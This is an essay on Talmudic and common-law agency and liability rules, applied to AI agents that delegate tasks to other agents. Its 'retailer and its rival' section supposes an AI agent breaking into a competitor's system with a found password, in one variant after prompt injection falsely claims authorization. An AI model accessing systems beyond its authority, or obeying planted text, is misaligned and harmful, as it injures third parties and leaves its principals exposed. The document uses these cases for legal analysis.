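# When an AI agent does wrong, who answers: Jewish agency law, employer liability and chains of delegation

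## Acting through another: the question and an example

To act through another is to have someone else do something on one's behalf, so that the result counts as one's own. If a buyer sends a broker to purchase land, the buyer owns the land when the broker signs, even if the buyer is asleep at the time. In legal terms, the buyer is the principal and the broker is the agent. Singapore Law Watch, a legal information site, describes the agent as in a sense an extension of the principal. Jewish law also recognizes agency. Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, lists buying land, proposing marriage and giving charity as things an agent can do. It adds that a person can count as an agent without being appointed, provided the act benefits the principal and the principal would have agreed to it.

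When an agent does harm, it can be hard to decide who should answer for it. The principal may have wanted the result without carrying out the act, while the agent carried it out on the principal's business. If judges held only the agent responsible, anyone with money could avoid punishment by hiring someone else to commit a crime. Holding only the principal responsible would excuse a hired agent who knew what he was doing. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* describes agency law as both enabling principals to act through agents and keeping them from escaping liability by doing so.

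In the Talmud, a competent agent who carries out a wrongful errand generally answers for it alone, whereas at common law an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employee chose the wrong freely. The difference now also matters for software that acts on people's behalf. Scholars of liability for AI agents have leaned heavily on the common law, and *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a preliminary survey of that work, lists civil, religious and customary law among its omissions. One exception is the essayist latinum, who in *The Long Hand* discusses the Talmudic rule alongside innocent agency, the criminal-law doctrine that a person who commits a crime through a child or an unwitting postman is the offender.

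### Two bodies of law

Jewish law developed through commentary. Its oldest rabbinic layer is the Mishnah, a collection of terse rulings that Rabbi Judah the Prince compiled in Roman Palestine around 200 CE. Scholars argued over those rulings for about three more centuries, and editors in Babylonia gathered the arguments into the Babylonian Talmud. One ruling in the Mishnah covers who is liable when a person sends someone else with a fire and it does damage. The scholars of the Talmud quote the ruling, object that an agent should count as the sender, and answer with the rule that there is no agency for wrongdoing (*ein shaliach li-dvar aveirah*).

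In eleventh-century France, Rashi wrote a commentary explaining the Talmud almost phrase by phrase. The Tosafists who followed him compared passages and tried to resolve the contradictions between them, and much of the argument about agency comes from their work. Codifiers wanted to give people usable rules. Maimonides wrote his code in twelfth-century Egypt, and Joseph Karo published the *Shulchan Aruch*, still the standard code, in the sixteenth century. Later scholars continued the debate in commentaries on both codes.

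Rabbis answer new questions in written replies called responsa. In its winter 2025–26 issue, Scribe Quarterly discusses a responsum on AI that the Conservative movement adopted about six years earlier. It leaves liability with the person who appointed the machine. Rabbinical courts today mostly hear disputes about money when both sides consent, so a company with a computer-crime problem is unlikely to appear before one, and the texts are of interest mainly for their reasoning.

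The common law is the law that English judges built up case by case and that the United States and many other countries inherited. A court decides a dispute and gives reasons, and later courts follow the decision or explain why their case is different. A single rule may therefore be spread across hundreds of judgments. In the United States, the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, collects such rules into volumes called Restatements. According to a Brooklyn Law School library guide, the Institute's committees examine cases, identify trends and state them as principles, which takes between nine and 21 years. The ALI Adviser, the Institute's own site, describes a Restatement as more like a code than a compilation of what judges have said.

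Restatements are not binding, but law students learn to treat them as "highly persuasive," as Balganesh (2022) recalls in *Relying on Restatements*. The most important one for acting through others is the third Restatement of Agency, from 2006.

### Four grounds on which a principal may answer

A principal can be answerable for harm on four different grounds, and much confusion comes from arguing about one as if it were another.

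The most direct way to hold a principal responsible is attribution, which treats the agent's act as the principal's own. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agency relationship exists only when the principal shows assent to the agent's acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The Talmudic maxim is that a person's agent is like himself. Attribution is routine for contracts and purchases. For torts, meaning civil wrongs for which the injured person can sue, the clearest case is a principal who orders the wrongful act. H2O's *Tort Liability* (2025), a short text for law students, gives the example of someone who hires a person to fight another and must pay for the damage. A principal who approves the act afterwards is also liable. Lumen Learning, a publisher of open textbooks, traces this result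 to a general principle that nobody escapes liability by delegating an unlawful act, and gives the example of a syndicate that hires a hitman. The Talmudic rule on wrongdoing prevents the agent's act from being attributed to the principal.

Vicarious liability makes a principal liable for an agent's wrong because of the relationship between them, even if the principal neither ordered the act nor was careless. The main example is respondeat superior, the rule that an employer is liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of employment. The American Law Institute treats an agent as an employee if the principal has the right to direct how the work is done, whether or not the principal uses that right. Businesses are not usually liable for the torts of independent contractors, as Van Loo (2020) explains in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*.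 This is a large exception in an economy that relies on outside suppliers. Courts distinguish contractors from employees by looking at the contract and at the control actually exercised.

A principal may also be personally at fault for giving bad instructions, choosing an agent carelessly or supervising poorly, and the injured party has to prove that fault. H2O's example is a pizzeria that hires a driver knowing that he likes to drive blindfolded. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies these rules to AI. A person who picks an unsuitable AI agent may be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then picks other agents for parts of the job, the claim against the person is more likely to be for negligent supervision. In either case the harm must have been foreseeable, and it is unclear how much of an AI agent's conduct can be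 foreseen.

The last ground for liability does not require an agent. People answer for harm done by things they own or hazards they create, such as an ox that gores, a pit left open in the road or a fire that spreads to the next field. Sefaria's *AI and Halachah*, a collection of sources for study, applies these old models of damage to the self-driving car and raises the question of whether the owner, the manufacturer or the designer of the failed system should pay. The nearest modern counterpart is product liability, which covers defects in design, in manufacture and in the warnings given to users. It is usually strict, so the maker's care is no defence. Much of the liability for AI may turn out to rest on this ground, because the American Law Institute in 2006 classed computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and denied that they could be agents.

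The grounds can overlap, and an injured person will normally plead as many as the facts allow. Under American law, according to H2O, agents are always liable for their own torts, even when the principal is liable too. This helps the victim when the agent is a person who can pay damages. But an AI system owns nothing and no court can summon it, so a rule that puts the whole wrong on the agent could leave the victim with no one to sue, unless another person is liable on a different ground.

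Liability to pay, criminal punishment and moral guilt are separate matters. An employer who pays for a delivery driver's collision has not committed a crime and need not be morally at fault. Conversely, Talmudic law recognises people who are exempt in a human court but "liable by the laws of Heaven", meaning that they owe a duty no court will enforce. *Operational Agency* (2026) recounts how companies came to bear civil liability fairly easily, while criminal law, with its guilty minds and prison terms, was harder to extend to them. Courts imputed the intent of senior officers to the company, and lawyers still argue about whether a fine punishes it. A rule that determines who must compensate a misbehaving company's rival may therefore not determine who, if anyone, deserves a conviction.

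### AI agents and the handing on of work

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as using software or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, contrasts it with a language model that only produces text on request, leaving a person to decide what to do with it. To build an agent, developers connect a general-purpose model to tools such as a web browser and a memory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the connecting software scaffolding. The model drafts a plan, takes a step, and uses the result to choose the next one. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, ordered groceries by typing and clicking in a browser, as a customer would.

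Instructions to an AI agent tend to leave out most of what matters legally. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months. The user does not specify the platform, the goods, the customers or the permissible ways of winning them. A human agent would also have to fill those gaps, but would have some sense of what the law forbids and a personal reason to fear breaking it.

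An AI agent can also pass work on. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists delegating tasks to other agents among the ordinary ways AI agents interact with their environment. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes two ways to delegate. The agent may create a new agent for part of the task, often to be deleted when the task is done, or it may give that part to an agent that already exists. The existing agent can belong to a different company. Google launched a standard for exchanges between agents, Agent2Agent or A2A, in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* records its spread through business. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. The foundation explains that each agent publishes a card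 describing what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and sends over a task, "without a human brokering the handoff".

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that delegating a job requires assigning authority and responsibility for each part, as well as dividing it up. The American Law Institute similarly defines a sub-agent as a person whom an agent appoints, with authority to do so, to perform part of the principal's business, and for whose conduct the appointing agent is responsible to the principal. Engineers, however, use "sub-agent" for any program that takes over part of a task, whether or not anyone authorised the handover.

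### The retailer and its rival

Suppose a retailer asks its AI agent to find out what a rival will charge next season. The agent finds another company's AI agent that offers market research and passes the task to it. This second agent comes across a password to the rival's computer system, uses it to enter the system and copies the file of future prices. The rival loses $400,000 as a result. No human at the retailer or the research company sees the password or knows of the entry until it is over. The case is invented, but AI agents did carry out real intrusions in 2026.

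Several parties might have to pay. The retailer is the user, because it set the task, and also the deployer of its own agent, because it put that agent to work. The research company deployed the agent that broke in. Each agent also has a developer who built it. How the loss should be divided among them depends on what the retailer asked for and what information the second agent had, which the example has not yet specified.

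In one variant, the retailer told its agent to break into the rival's system and get the file, and the agent passed the order on unchanged. If the AI agents were replaced by two human investigators, a common-law court would readily hold the retailer liable for what it ordered, but under the Talmudic rule the investigator who broke in would be solely liable because he or she could have refused.

In another version, the order was lawful. The retailer asked for the best available forecast of the rival's prices, which analysts can produce from public information, and said nothing about method. The second agent chose the unlawful means. The case for attributing the break-in to the retailer now looks much weaker, because the retailer never authorised it. The rival would do better to argue that the retailer chose or supervised its agent badly, or that it should be vicariously liable. The rule on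 independent contractors is an obstacle to the vicarious claim, since the second agent was working for another firm.

In the remaining variant the order was again lawful, but somebody had planted a text where the second agent would read it, claiming that the rival had authorised access. The agent believed it and went in. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system will process. A human researcher deceived by the same text would have believed that she was doing nothing wrong, and it is not obvious that a person can refuse a wrong she does not recognise. Whoever planted the text is plainly to blame, but that is of little use to the rival if the culprit is on another continent or is never identified.

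## The rule that there is no agency for wrongdoing

Under the Talmudic rule, a human investigator who obeys an order to break into a rival's computers is solely responsible for the break-in. This is an exception to the maxim that a person's agent is as himself (*shelucho shel adam kemoto*), which the Talmud discusses mainly in its tractate on betrothal. According to the Mishnah, a man can betroth a woman, and a woman can accept betrothal, either in person or through an agent. Later scholars looked for a basis in Scripture, and their search takes up much of Hadran's *Kiddushin 41*, an annotated translation of one folio of the tractate.

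The rabbis began with divorce. In Deuteronomy 24:1 a husband writes his wife a bill of divorce and "sends her" out of his house. The Hebrew verb shares its root with *shaliach* (agent), so the rabbis concluded that the husband may send the document through an agent. With different vowels the same letters mean "she sends", so they concluded that the wife may appoint an agent to receive it. They extended the law to betrothal because the next verse pairs leaving one marriage with entering another. For offerings, Rabbi Yehoshua ben Korḥa cited Exodus 12:6, where the whole assembly of Israel slaughters the Passover lamb. In practice one person in each group slaughters the lamb, so he reasoned that an agent's act must count as the act of those he represents.

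So an agent can complete a divorce while the husband is in another town, and can bring an offering for people who never touched the lamb. *Ein Shaliach Lidvar Aveirah*, a teacher's guide to the subject, adds that an agent can sell property. But the agent has to act as the principal would wish. Someone who sets aside the priests' share of another person's crop should give what the owner would have given, which is a fortieth if the owner is generous and a sixtieth if he is stingy. If the agent doesn't know, he should give a fiftieth. Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian scholar, applied the same principle to brothers dividing an inheritance. A small error in the division normally stands, but a brother who acted through an agent and lost by the error can reject the result, because he sent the agent to help him and not to harm him.

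Some duties cannot pass to an agent. Rabbi Michael Abraham, in *Kiddushin, Chapter 2, 5783, Lesson 25*, cites the thirteenth-century Italian commentator Isaiah di Trani, who asked why a person cannot tell a friend to sit in the festival booth for him. Di Trani answered that God placed this duty on the person's own body. The friend can build the booth, but his sitting in it does not fulfill anyone else's duty.

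### The fire and the competent adult

The Mishnah rules that a competent adult sent with a fire is liable for the damage. If the person sent is a minor, the sender is exempt in a human court but liable by the laws of Heaven. In Hadran's *Kiddushin 42*, the scholars object that the ruling on the competent adult contradicts the maxim that a person's agent is as himself, since under that maxim the sender legally burned the field and ought to pay.

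They reply that there is no agency for wrongdoing, and give the reason as a question: when the words of the master conflict with the words of the student, whose words should one obey? The master is God, who forbade the damage, and the student is the person who asked for it. The agent had instructions from both and followed the lower authority. Hadran's English version adds that the sender "bears no responsibility", which is not in the Aramaic. This addition goes too far, since on the next folio the scholars assume that a person who orders a killing bears some responsibility before Heaven.

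The scholars then raised a counterexample to the rule. People who put Temple property to private use owed a guilt-offering, and an early teaching held that when an agent did this on instructions, the sender owed the offering. The scholars explained the teaching by a verbal analogy, because the word "sin" occurs both in the law about Temple property and in the law about the priests' share of the crop. They reasoned that since an agent can set aside the priests' share, an agent's misuse of Temple property can also count as the sender's.

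Interpreters might still infer from the exception for Temple property that agency works for every wrong. Chaim Weber, in *From the Daf*, explains the rabbinic convention behind such inferences. When Scripture lays down a law in one case, interpreters may extend it to similar cases. Stating the same law in a second case would then be superfluous, so its presence shows that the law holds only in those two cases. The scholars therefore needed a second exception to rule out the general inference.

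The scholars had two candidates. The first was the case of a person who holds someone else's goods for safekeeping and takes them for himself. The school of Hillel read the phrase "for every matter of trespass" in Exodus 22:8 as extending liability to a keeper who tells his slave or agent to take the goods. But the school of Shammai read the phrase as making the keeper liable for merely intending the misuse. To accommodate that school, the scholars turned to a second case, the thief who slaughters or sells a stolen ox or sheep and must pay four or five times its value. Exodus 21:37 mentions slaughter beside sale. Since a sale always needs a second person, they inferred that a thief who has someone else slaughter the animal also owes the penalty.

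On these readings, the Talmud finds three exceptions in Scripture: the misuse of consecrated property, the misappropriation of a deposit, and the slaughter or sale of a stolen animal. In each, the agent could have refused, but the wrong still counts as the sender's. An agent's freedom to refuse therefore does not make it impossible in principle to attribute the wrong to the sender.

Some scholars rejected the convention that two matching cases do not support a general rule, so they needed a verse that expressly ruled agency out. Hadran's *Kiddushin 43* identifies the verse as Leviticus 17:4, which condemns a person who slaughters an offering outside the Temple and twice calls him "that man". The first occurrence means that he is liable for his own act and not for his agent's. The second would be redundant if it concerned the same offence, so these scholars applied it to the whole Torah. Those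 who accepted the convention could use the phrase for other purposes, such as exempting people who slaughter an offering outside the Temple under compulsion, unwittingly or by mistake.

Commentators disagree about whether the verses replace the argument about master and student or support it. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *A Shaliach for an Aveira*, a short study from an Israeli religious college, illustrates why this matters with the case of a man who sends an agent to betroth a woman he may not marry. If the argument means that nobody seriously appoints an agent to sin, the agent had no authority and the betrothal is void. If the verses only stop the sin from passing to the sender, the agent still represents him and the betrothal can bind. According to Abraham's *Agency Matters*, most authorities hold that such acts are valid but that the sender is not liable. Abraham also doubts that one must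 choose between the argument and the verses, since the verses may establish a rule that the argument explains.

### Attribution and cause

An agent's free choice might break either of two connections between the sender and the harm. One is attribution, which means that the agent's act counts as the sender's. The other is causal, in that the sender's request led to the harm. One connection can exist without the other. Members of a Passover group who are asleep when the lamb is slaughtered still count as having slaughtered it. A man who breaks down a fence, letting his neighbour's animal wander off, has helped to cause a loss without using any agent.

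Abraham suggests that the Mishnah's ruling on the fire was originally about causation alone, since only the verb "sends" hints at agency. The scholars of the Talmud introduced the question of attribution when they quoted the maxim to deny it. But denying attribution doesn't explain why the Mishnah mentions no debt under the laws of Heaven when the carrier is an adult. A person who hands the fire to a child owes at least that for causing damage indirectly. Abraham thinks the argument about master and student can also explain this difference. The competent adult had his own judgement and should have used it, so the sender is too remote to count even as an indirect cause.

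Common lawyers make a very similar point about causation. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the Oxford legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by a later person usually displaces earlier conduct as the cause of a harm. In one of their examples, which also involves a fire, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken. Just as the flames are about to go out, a second man, who is not working with him, pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré held that the second man caused the forest fire, whether or not the first man had wanted one.

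The House of Lords relied on this principle in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* in 2007. Kennedy had filled a syringe with heroin and handed it to a man who injected himself and died. The man was an adult who chose freely and knew what he was taking, so the judges held that Kennedy had not caused the death. They quashed Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter.

The principle does not release people from liability for harm they ask others to do. The second man in the bracken example acts independently of the first, whereas an agent acts because the sender has given him a reason to. Hart and Honoré treated inducing another person to do wrong as separate from ordinary causation. In English criminal law, a killer's free choice means that the person who hired him did not cause the death in the way the killer did, but the hirer can still be convicted as an accomplice to murder because prosecutors do not have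 to prove that kind of causation.

Jewish law offers less by the second route. It has a distinct offence of incitement, but on the plain reading this covers only incitement to idolatry, as Abraham points out in *Kiddushin, Chapter 2, 5783, Lecture 24*. The two traditions give different weight to the agent's choice. Hart and Honoré asked whether the later person acted freely and knew the facts, while the rabbis also asked whom he ought to have obeyed. The Talmudic argument applies directly to a soldier or servant who feels he has little choice, because he owed obedience to God above any human master.

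### What stays with the sender

Murder is the hardest case for the rule. An early teaching quoted in Kiddushin 43a says that if a person tells his agent to go and kill someone, the killer is liable and the sender is exempt. Shammai the Elder, who taught around the beginning of the Common Era, disagreed in the name of the prophet Haggai and held the sender liable. His proof was the prophet Nathan's accusation against King David: "Him you have slain with the sword of the children of Ammon."

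My Jewish Learning's *Kiddushin 43* retells the story behind the verse. David slept with Bathsheba while her husband Uriah was away fighting the Ammonites, and she became pregnant. David called Uriah home, hoping he would sleep with his wife and appear to be the father. Uriah refused to enjoy the comforts of home while his comrades were in the field, so David sent him back with a letter telling the general, Joab, to put Uriah where the fighting was fiercest and then fall back. The Ammonites killed him. Although David had not touched Uriah and Joab had only moved troops, Nathan told David that he, David, was the killer.

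The scholars of the Talmud offered three explanations of Shammai's dissent. The first is that he meant it generally, because he believed that two matching cases in Scripture establish a rule, which would make agency for wrongdoing the norm. Rava thought that even then Shammai would make an exception for forbidden sex and forbidden food, because nowhere in the Torah does one person have the bodily enjoyment and another bear the liability. The second explanation is that Shammai thought murder was unique, because the verse expressly blames David. The third is that he meant liability under the laws of Heaven.

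This last explanation implies that the majority thought the sender exempt even before Heaven, since Shammai supposedly differed from them by holding him liable there. The scholars rejected that implication. They concluded that both sides held the sender liable before Heaven and disagreed only about whether he faced a "great judgment" or a small one. My Jewish Learning describes the discussion as steadily shifting blame from the person who ordered the death to the person who carried it out. That fairly describes what happens to Shammai's view, but the scholars also concluded that his opponents considered the sender guilty.

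One passage clears David completely. Uriah had referred to Joab as "my lord" in the king's presence, which the scholars treated as rebellion, a capital crime. The Posen Library's *Redeeming David* reproduces another Talmudic text that makes the same argument, alongside a defence to the charge of adultery, that David's soldiers gave their wives conditional divorces before going to war. Both arguments protect David's reputation, but the first depends on Uriah's guilt, so it does not help someone who has an innocent person killed.

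Maimonides made the sender's guilt a rule in *Rotzeach uShmirat Nefesh Chapter 2*, part of his code's treatment of murder. Under this rule, a person who hires a killer is a shedder of blood and deserves death at God's hands, though a court may not execute him under the ordinary law. Maimonides relied on Genesis 9:5, where God demands an account for a human life "from the hand of a man". He applied the same rule to someone who sends his servants to kill and someone who ties up a victim in front of a lion. The hired killer can choose to obey God and the lion cannot, but the person behind the death is in the same position in both cases, so the killer's free choice does not lessen the hirer's guilt. In Maimonides' account, the hirer is spared execution because he did not kill with his own hands.

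Maimonides' code covers damage to property in the chapter *One Who Injures a Person or Property*. An owner who says "take this utensil and break it" has no claim against the person who does so. But if someone says "break so-and-so's utensil, and you will not be liable", the person who breaks it must pay despite the promise. Maimonides calls the one who gave the instruction a wicked man and a partner in the transgression, because he put a stumbling block before the blind and encouraged a wrongdoer. In the retailer's case, a human investigator would owe the $400,000, and those who gave the order would share the guilt, but a court would not make them pay.

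It is less clear whether such a partner owes the victim money before Heaven. In the tractate Bava Kamma, Rabbi Yehoshua lists four people who are exempt in human courts but liable by the laws of Heaven. One of them hires false witnesses, who are competent adults and could have refused to lie. The scholars of the Talmud rejected the idea that the argument about master and student releases the hirer before Heaven too (Bava Kamma 56a). The Mishnah, by contrast, mentions no heavenly liability for someone who gives a fire to a competent adult, and Abraham infers from this that there is none.

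Abraham discusses a view, reported by the Provençal scholar Menachem Meiri, that liability for damage by the laws of Heaven is a real debt. On this view, someone who doesn't pay is keeping another person's money, so he counts as a robber and is disqualified as a witness.

### Whether the argument clears the sender

The argument about master and student starts from the agent's duty to obey God, which means he cannot excuse himself by saying that he was only following orders. This is a convincing reason to hold the agent guilty, but a much weaker reason to exempt the sender, who owes God the same obedience and failed in it by making the request. Exempting the sender requires a further premise, and the commentators have proposed several.

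Joshua Falk, an early commentator on the *Shulchan Aruch*, framed the argument as the sender's plea that he thought the agent would not listen to him. The Tosafists had reasoned similarly. As Yeshivat Har Etzion explains their view, someone who asks another person to sin expects a refusal and so cannot have been serious about the appointment. A Talmudic passage about the serpent in Eden supports this interpretation, since it gives the defence to the tempter. It says the serpent could have argued that Eve should have listened to the master and not to the student. The medieval Spanish commentator Meir Abulafia concluded that a sender who does not raise the defence is liable.

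But many senders expect obedience. Someone who hires a professional killer, for example, does not expect him to refuse on religious grounds. Moses Isserles, whose notes adapted the *Shulchan Aruch* for the Jews of central and eastern Europe, therefore held that the sender is liable if the agent was a known offender. In the seventeenth century Shabbatai HaKohen disagreed. He thought that the exemption rested on the verses, which do not distinguish between agents with good and bad records. Weber applies the dispute to hired killers and concludes that a rabbinical court could hold the hirer responsible on Isserles's view but not on HaKohen's.

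Abraham raises another difficulty for Falk. If nobody seriously appoints an agent to sin, then a person who sends an agent to take Temple property has not appointed one either, and it is hard to see how Scripture could make him liable through agency. All three exceptions seem to require a real appointment. The sender's expectations may explain why some senders deserve leniency, but they do not adequately explain the whole rule.

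Akiva Eiger, writing around 1800, based the argument on what the agent ought to do. The agent should listen to God, whatever the sender expected, so the rule applies even if the agent is a defiant sinner who was always going to obey the sender. The power to appoint an agent comes from the Torah, and in Eiger's view the Torah does not grant it for sins. Abraham suggests another reading, in which the agent can still represent the sender for legal purposes. On this reading the act is valid, but the agent bears the blame because he chose to follow a human order over a divine one.

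Eiger's reading and Abraham's both explain why the agent's sin does not become the sender's, but neither gives a reason to think that the sender did nothing wrong in asking. Both are consistent with Maimonides' description of the sender as a partner in the transgression. The argument proves that the agent is guilty and limits what a court can attribute to the sender.

### One culprit or two

Rashi's commentary seems to rule out a court holding both the sender and the agent liable when both did wrong. He takes the scholars' objection that a person's agent is as himself to mean that the sender should be liable instead of the agent. He takes their reply that there is no agency for wrongdoing to mean that the agent acted on his own account and is therefore the one liable. Abraham describes this as a zero-sum game, in which liability can move between the two but they cannot share it.

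Di Trani disagreed. In his view, nothing could have exempted the agent, who was competent and knew what he was doing. The objection was only about whether the sender should be liable as well. In a case of damage, that liability would have made the sender something like a guarantor. The victim would claim first from the agent who burned the field, then from the sender if the agent had nothing to collect. Abraham suggests that for offences that carry a flogging, the same logic would have led to both being flogged. Punishing both offenders does not raise the problem of compensating a victim twice.

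Di Trani's account suits wrongdoing better. Rashi's fits a purchase or a betrothal, where the agent uses a power that belongs to the principal. An agent who betroths a woman on someone else's behalf does not become her husband, and she can have only one. But nobody needs another person's power to burn a field. The act is fully the arsonist's own, and a court could attribute it to both him and the sender.

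HaKohen came close to this position when he considered the three exceptions. He asked whether the verses that make the sender liable also exempt the agent. Abraham suggests that even Rashi could accept shared liability in those cases. Under the general rule, an agent already answers for his own wrongs, so a verse that creates an exception may only make the sender liable as well.

Outside the exceptions, di Trani accepted that the sender pays nothing, and his account leaves the verses as the main reason for this. A practical defence of the rule is that it gives agents a strong incentive to refuse. My Jewish Learning draws a similar lesson from the story of David, that people need the courage to say no when the powerful tell them to do evil. But an agent who is fully liable has that incentive whether or not the sender is liable too, and releasing the sender removes one of the sender's reasons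 not to ask.

Maimonides wrote that a king may execute someone who hired a killer, and that a court may do so if the times demand it. If neither does, the court must have the hirer beaten almost to death and imprisoned in harsh conditions for years. Otherwise, he warned, others would arrange to have their enemies killed the same way and expect to escape punishment.

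## Agents without obligation, choice or understanding

The argument about master and student applies only to an agent who owes obedience to God and is able to give it. Wrongs can also be committed through a yard, which has no duties and makes no choices, or through a small child, who can choose but is not yet bound by the commandments. If a sender escapes liability because the agent should have refused, we would expect the sender to be liable whenever the agent had no duty or no power to refuse. Talmudic law reaches that result only sometimes. A thief is liable for a stolen animal that his yard holds for him, but a court will not make a man pay for the damage when he hands a child a glowing coal.

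### The stolen animal in the yard

In Talmudic law a person's enclosed property can acquire things for him, so a lost coin that lands in a man's yard may become his before he picks it up. The Steinsaltz Center's *Bava Metzia Daf 10b*, an annotated translation, presents a rabbinic disagreement about how this works through the case of a minor girl who owns a yard. Rabbi Yannai thought the yard acts as an extension of its owner's hand, so the girl can acquire things with her yard just as she can with her hand. Abba Kohen Bardela thought the yard acts as its owner's agent, and since a minor cannot appoint agents, the girl's yard acquires nothing for her.

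Yeshivat Har Etzion's *chatzer yad* explains how a yard can be an agent even though nobody appoints it. The explanation relies on the rule that one person may take something beneficial on another's behalf without being appointed first. A yard can then count as a standing agent that takes in whatever benefits its owner. Rashi found this so natural that he thought it needed no verse to support it.

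Theft poses a problem for the idea that a yard acquires property as its owner's agent. Exodus 22:3 requires a thief to pay double if the stolen animal is found "in his hand", and an early teaching extends the penalty to an animal found on his roof, in his yard or in his enclosure. Rashi gives the example of a man who locks his gate on an animal that has wandered into his yard, in order to steal it. He has not touched the animal, but the yard has acquired it for him. If the yard acquired it as his agent, the principal is being penalized for a theft his agent carried out, which the rule against agency for wrongdoing does not allow.

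Two of the scholars responded to the difficulty by narrowing the rule, and still treated the yard as an agent. They could have avoided the difficulty by treating the yard as its owner's hand, as everyone did in the law of divorce.

Ravina confined the rule to agents who are subject to the obligation, meaning that the norm the act breaks also applies to them. Rashi ties this to the argument about master and student, because an agent who is himself under the prohibition should have obeyed God and left the errand undone. That reasoning doesn't apply to a yard, so its owner is liable.

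Rav Sama confined the rule to agents who can choose whether to do the errand. A yard cannot choose whether people put things in it, so its owner is liable on his test too.

The scholars tested Ravina's answer with the case of a man who tells a married woman or a slave to steal for him. Neither normally had property of their own or paid for injuries they caused. If that means they are not subject to the obligation, the man who sent them ought to pay. The scholars replied that both do owe the money but cannot pay it yet. If the woman's husband divorces her, or the slave's owner frees him, the debt falls due. Ravina's test therefore depends only on whether the agent owes the money, even if the victim cannot collect it. This is hard on the victim, who may wait years for the thief to pay and cannot collect from the man who gave the order.

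### An agent who is free to refuse but has no duty to

A yard has neither obligation nor choice, so we cannot tell from it which of the two matters. The Talmud gives two cases in which the agent can refuse but is not bound by the norm.

A priest may not marry a divorced woman, though other Israelites may. Suppose a priest asks an ordinary Israelite to betroth a divorcée for him. Rashi notes that the priest's offence begins with the betrothal, before any married life, so the relevant act is the Israelite's. Under Rav Sama's test, the priest is not liable because the Israelite was free to decline. Under Ravina's test, the priest is liable because the prohibition does not apply to the Israelite.

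The other case concerns Leviticus 19:27, which forbids men to round off the hair at the corners of the head. The prohibition covers both the man who cuts and the man who lets his hair be cut, but it does not apply to women. A man asks a woman to cut a young boy's hair in this way. The woman is exempt and the boy is too young to be bound by the commandment, so the prohibition applies only to the man who asked, and he did not do the cutting. Rashi explains that the Talmud chose a boy because a grown man would usually refuse such a haircut.

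Under Rav Sama's test, nobody in these cases breaks the priestly law or the law about hair. The Steinsaltz Center's English version adds that Rav Sama would hold the agent liable instead, but an Israelite cannot be liable under a law that applies only to priests. Under his test, anyone could evade a prohibition by finding a helper it doesn't bind. Ravina's test prevents this, but it makes one person answer for what another freely chose to do.

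The Tosafists asked why the priest in the Talmud's example sends an Israelite rather than a fellow priest. They answered that a fellow priest is subject to the obligation, because he would commit an offence if he betrothed the woman for himself. The Israelite does break a different law by helping, the one against putting a stumbling block before the blind. But the Tosafists held that this general duty not to assist in sin is not enough, and that the agent must be under the particular prohibition the sender wants to get around.

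Ravina's test needs this narrow definition, because almost any adult Jew who helps with a sin breaks the law about stumbling blocks. But the definition also leaves his reasoning open to an objection. God had told the Israelite not to help the priest sin, so the Israelite too had a master's words to obey. Abraham grants that the argument about master and student is weaker when the agent does not commit the sender's offence, but adds that one can still say the agent should have refused to bring that offence about.

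The Tosafists also asked what practical difference the dispute makes, because according to Rava a court does not flog a priest for the betrothal alone. One of their answers is that if the priest goes on to sleep with the woman, he is flogged for the betrothal as well. The other is that the dispute decides whether the couple are betrothed, since they are betrothed only if the Israelite counts as the priest's agent. This answer conflicts with the view of most authorities that an agent's forbidden act remains valid even where the sender escapes punishment.

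Hart and Honoré asked whether a free and informed choice came between the first person's conduct and the harm, and Rav Sama's test is close to theirs. Ravina asked whether the person who made the choice was under the norm at all, a question that has no real place in Hart and Honoré's account. Moses Isserles (the Rema) sided with Ravina in his gloss on the *Shulchan Aruch* (Choshen Mishpat 182:1, in the volume on civil law). He ruled that the rule that there is no agency for wrongdoing applies only if the agent is subject to the obligation. If the agent is not, he represents the sender even for a wrong.

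The laws of the Sabbath do not bind a non-Jew, so under Ravina's test, cooking he does for a Jew on the Sabbath would seem to count as the Jew's own and violate Torah law. Jews have long asked non-Jews to work for them on the Sabbath, and although the rabbis prohibited the practice, they did not treat the work as though the Jew had done it himself. Jacob Lorberbaum, whose early nineteenth-century commentary on civil law is known as the *Netivot*, raised this difficulty and tried to answer it. He argued that in the cases of the divorcée and the haircut, the forbidden result comes about in a Jew who is subject to the law, whereas when a non-Jew cooks on the Sabbath, there is no transgression to attribute to anyone.

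Abraham is not satisfied with this, because a minor is apparently no more subject to the obligation than a non-Jew is. He prefers an explanation found in Moses Sofer's writings, among others. On this view, the Sabbath requires a person's own body to rest, much as the commandment of the festival booth requires a person to sit in it, and someone else's labour does not disturb that rest. The explanation limits agency without changing Ravina's test. It also bears on machines, because Nevins (2019) uses Sabbath labour as his example in asking whether Jews are liable for what machines do on their behalf in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, the Conservative responsum on AI.

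### A child with a burning coal

The Mishnah's ruling on fire appears to contradict Ravina. It exempts someone who sends a fire with a minor, a mentally incompetent person or a deaf-mute. These are the three standard examples of an agent without understanding, and none of them is subject to any obligation. By Ravina's test, the sender should therefore pay, as the owner of the yard does, yet he is liable only by the laws of Heaven. The carrier does not pay either, because his incompetence frees him from responsibility, so a neighbour whose crop burns cannot recover damages from anyone in court.

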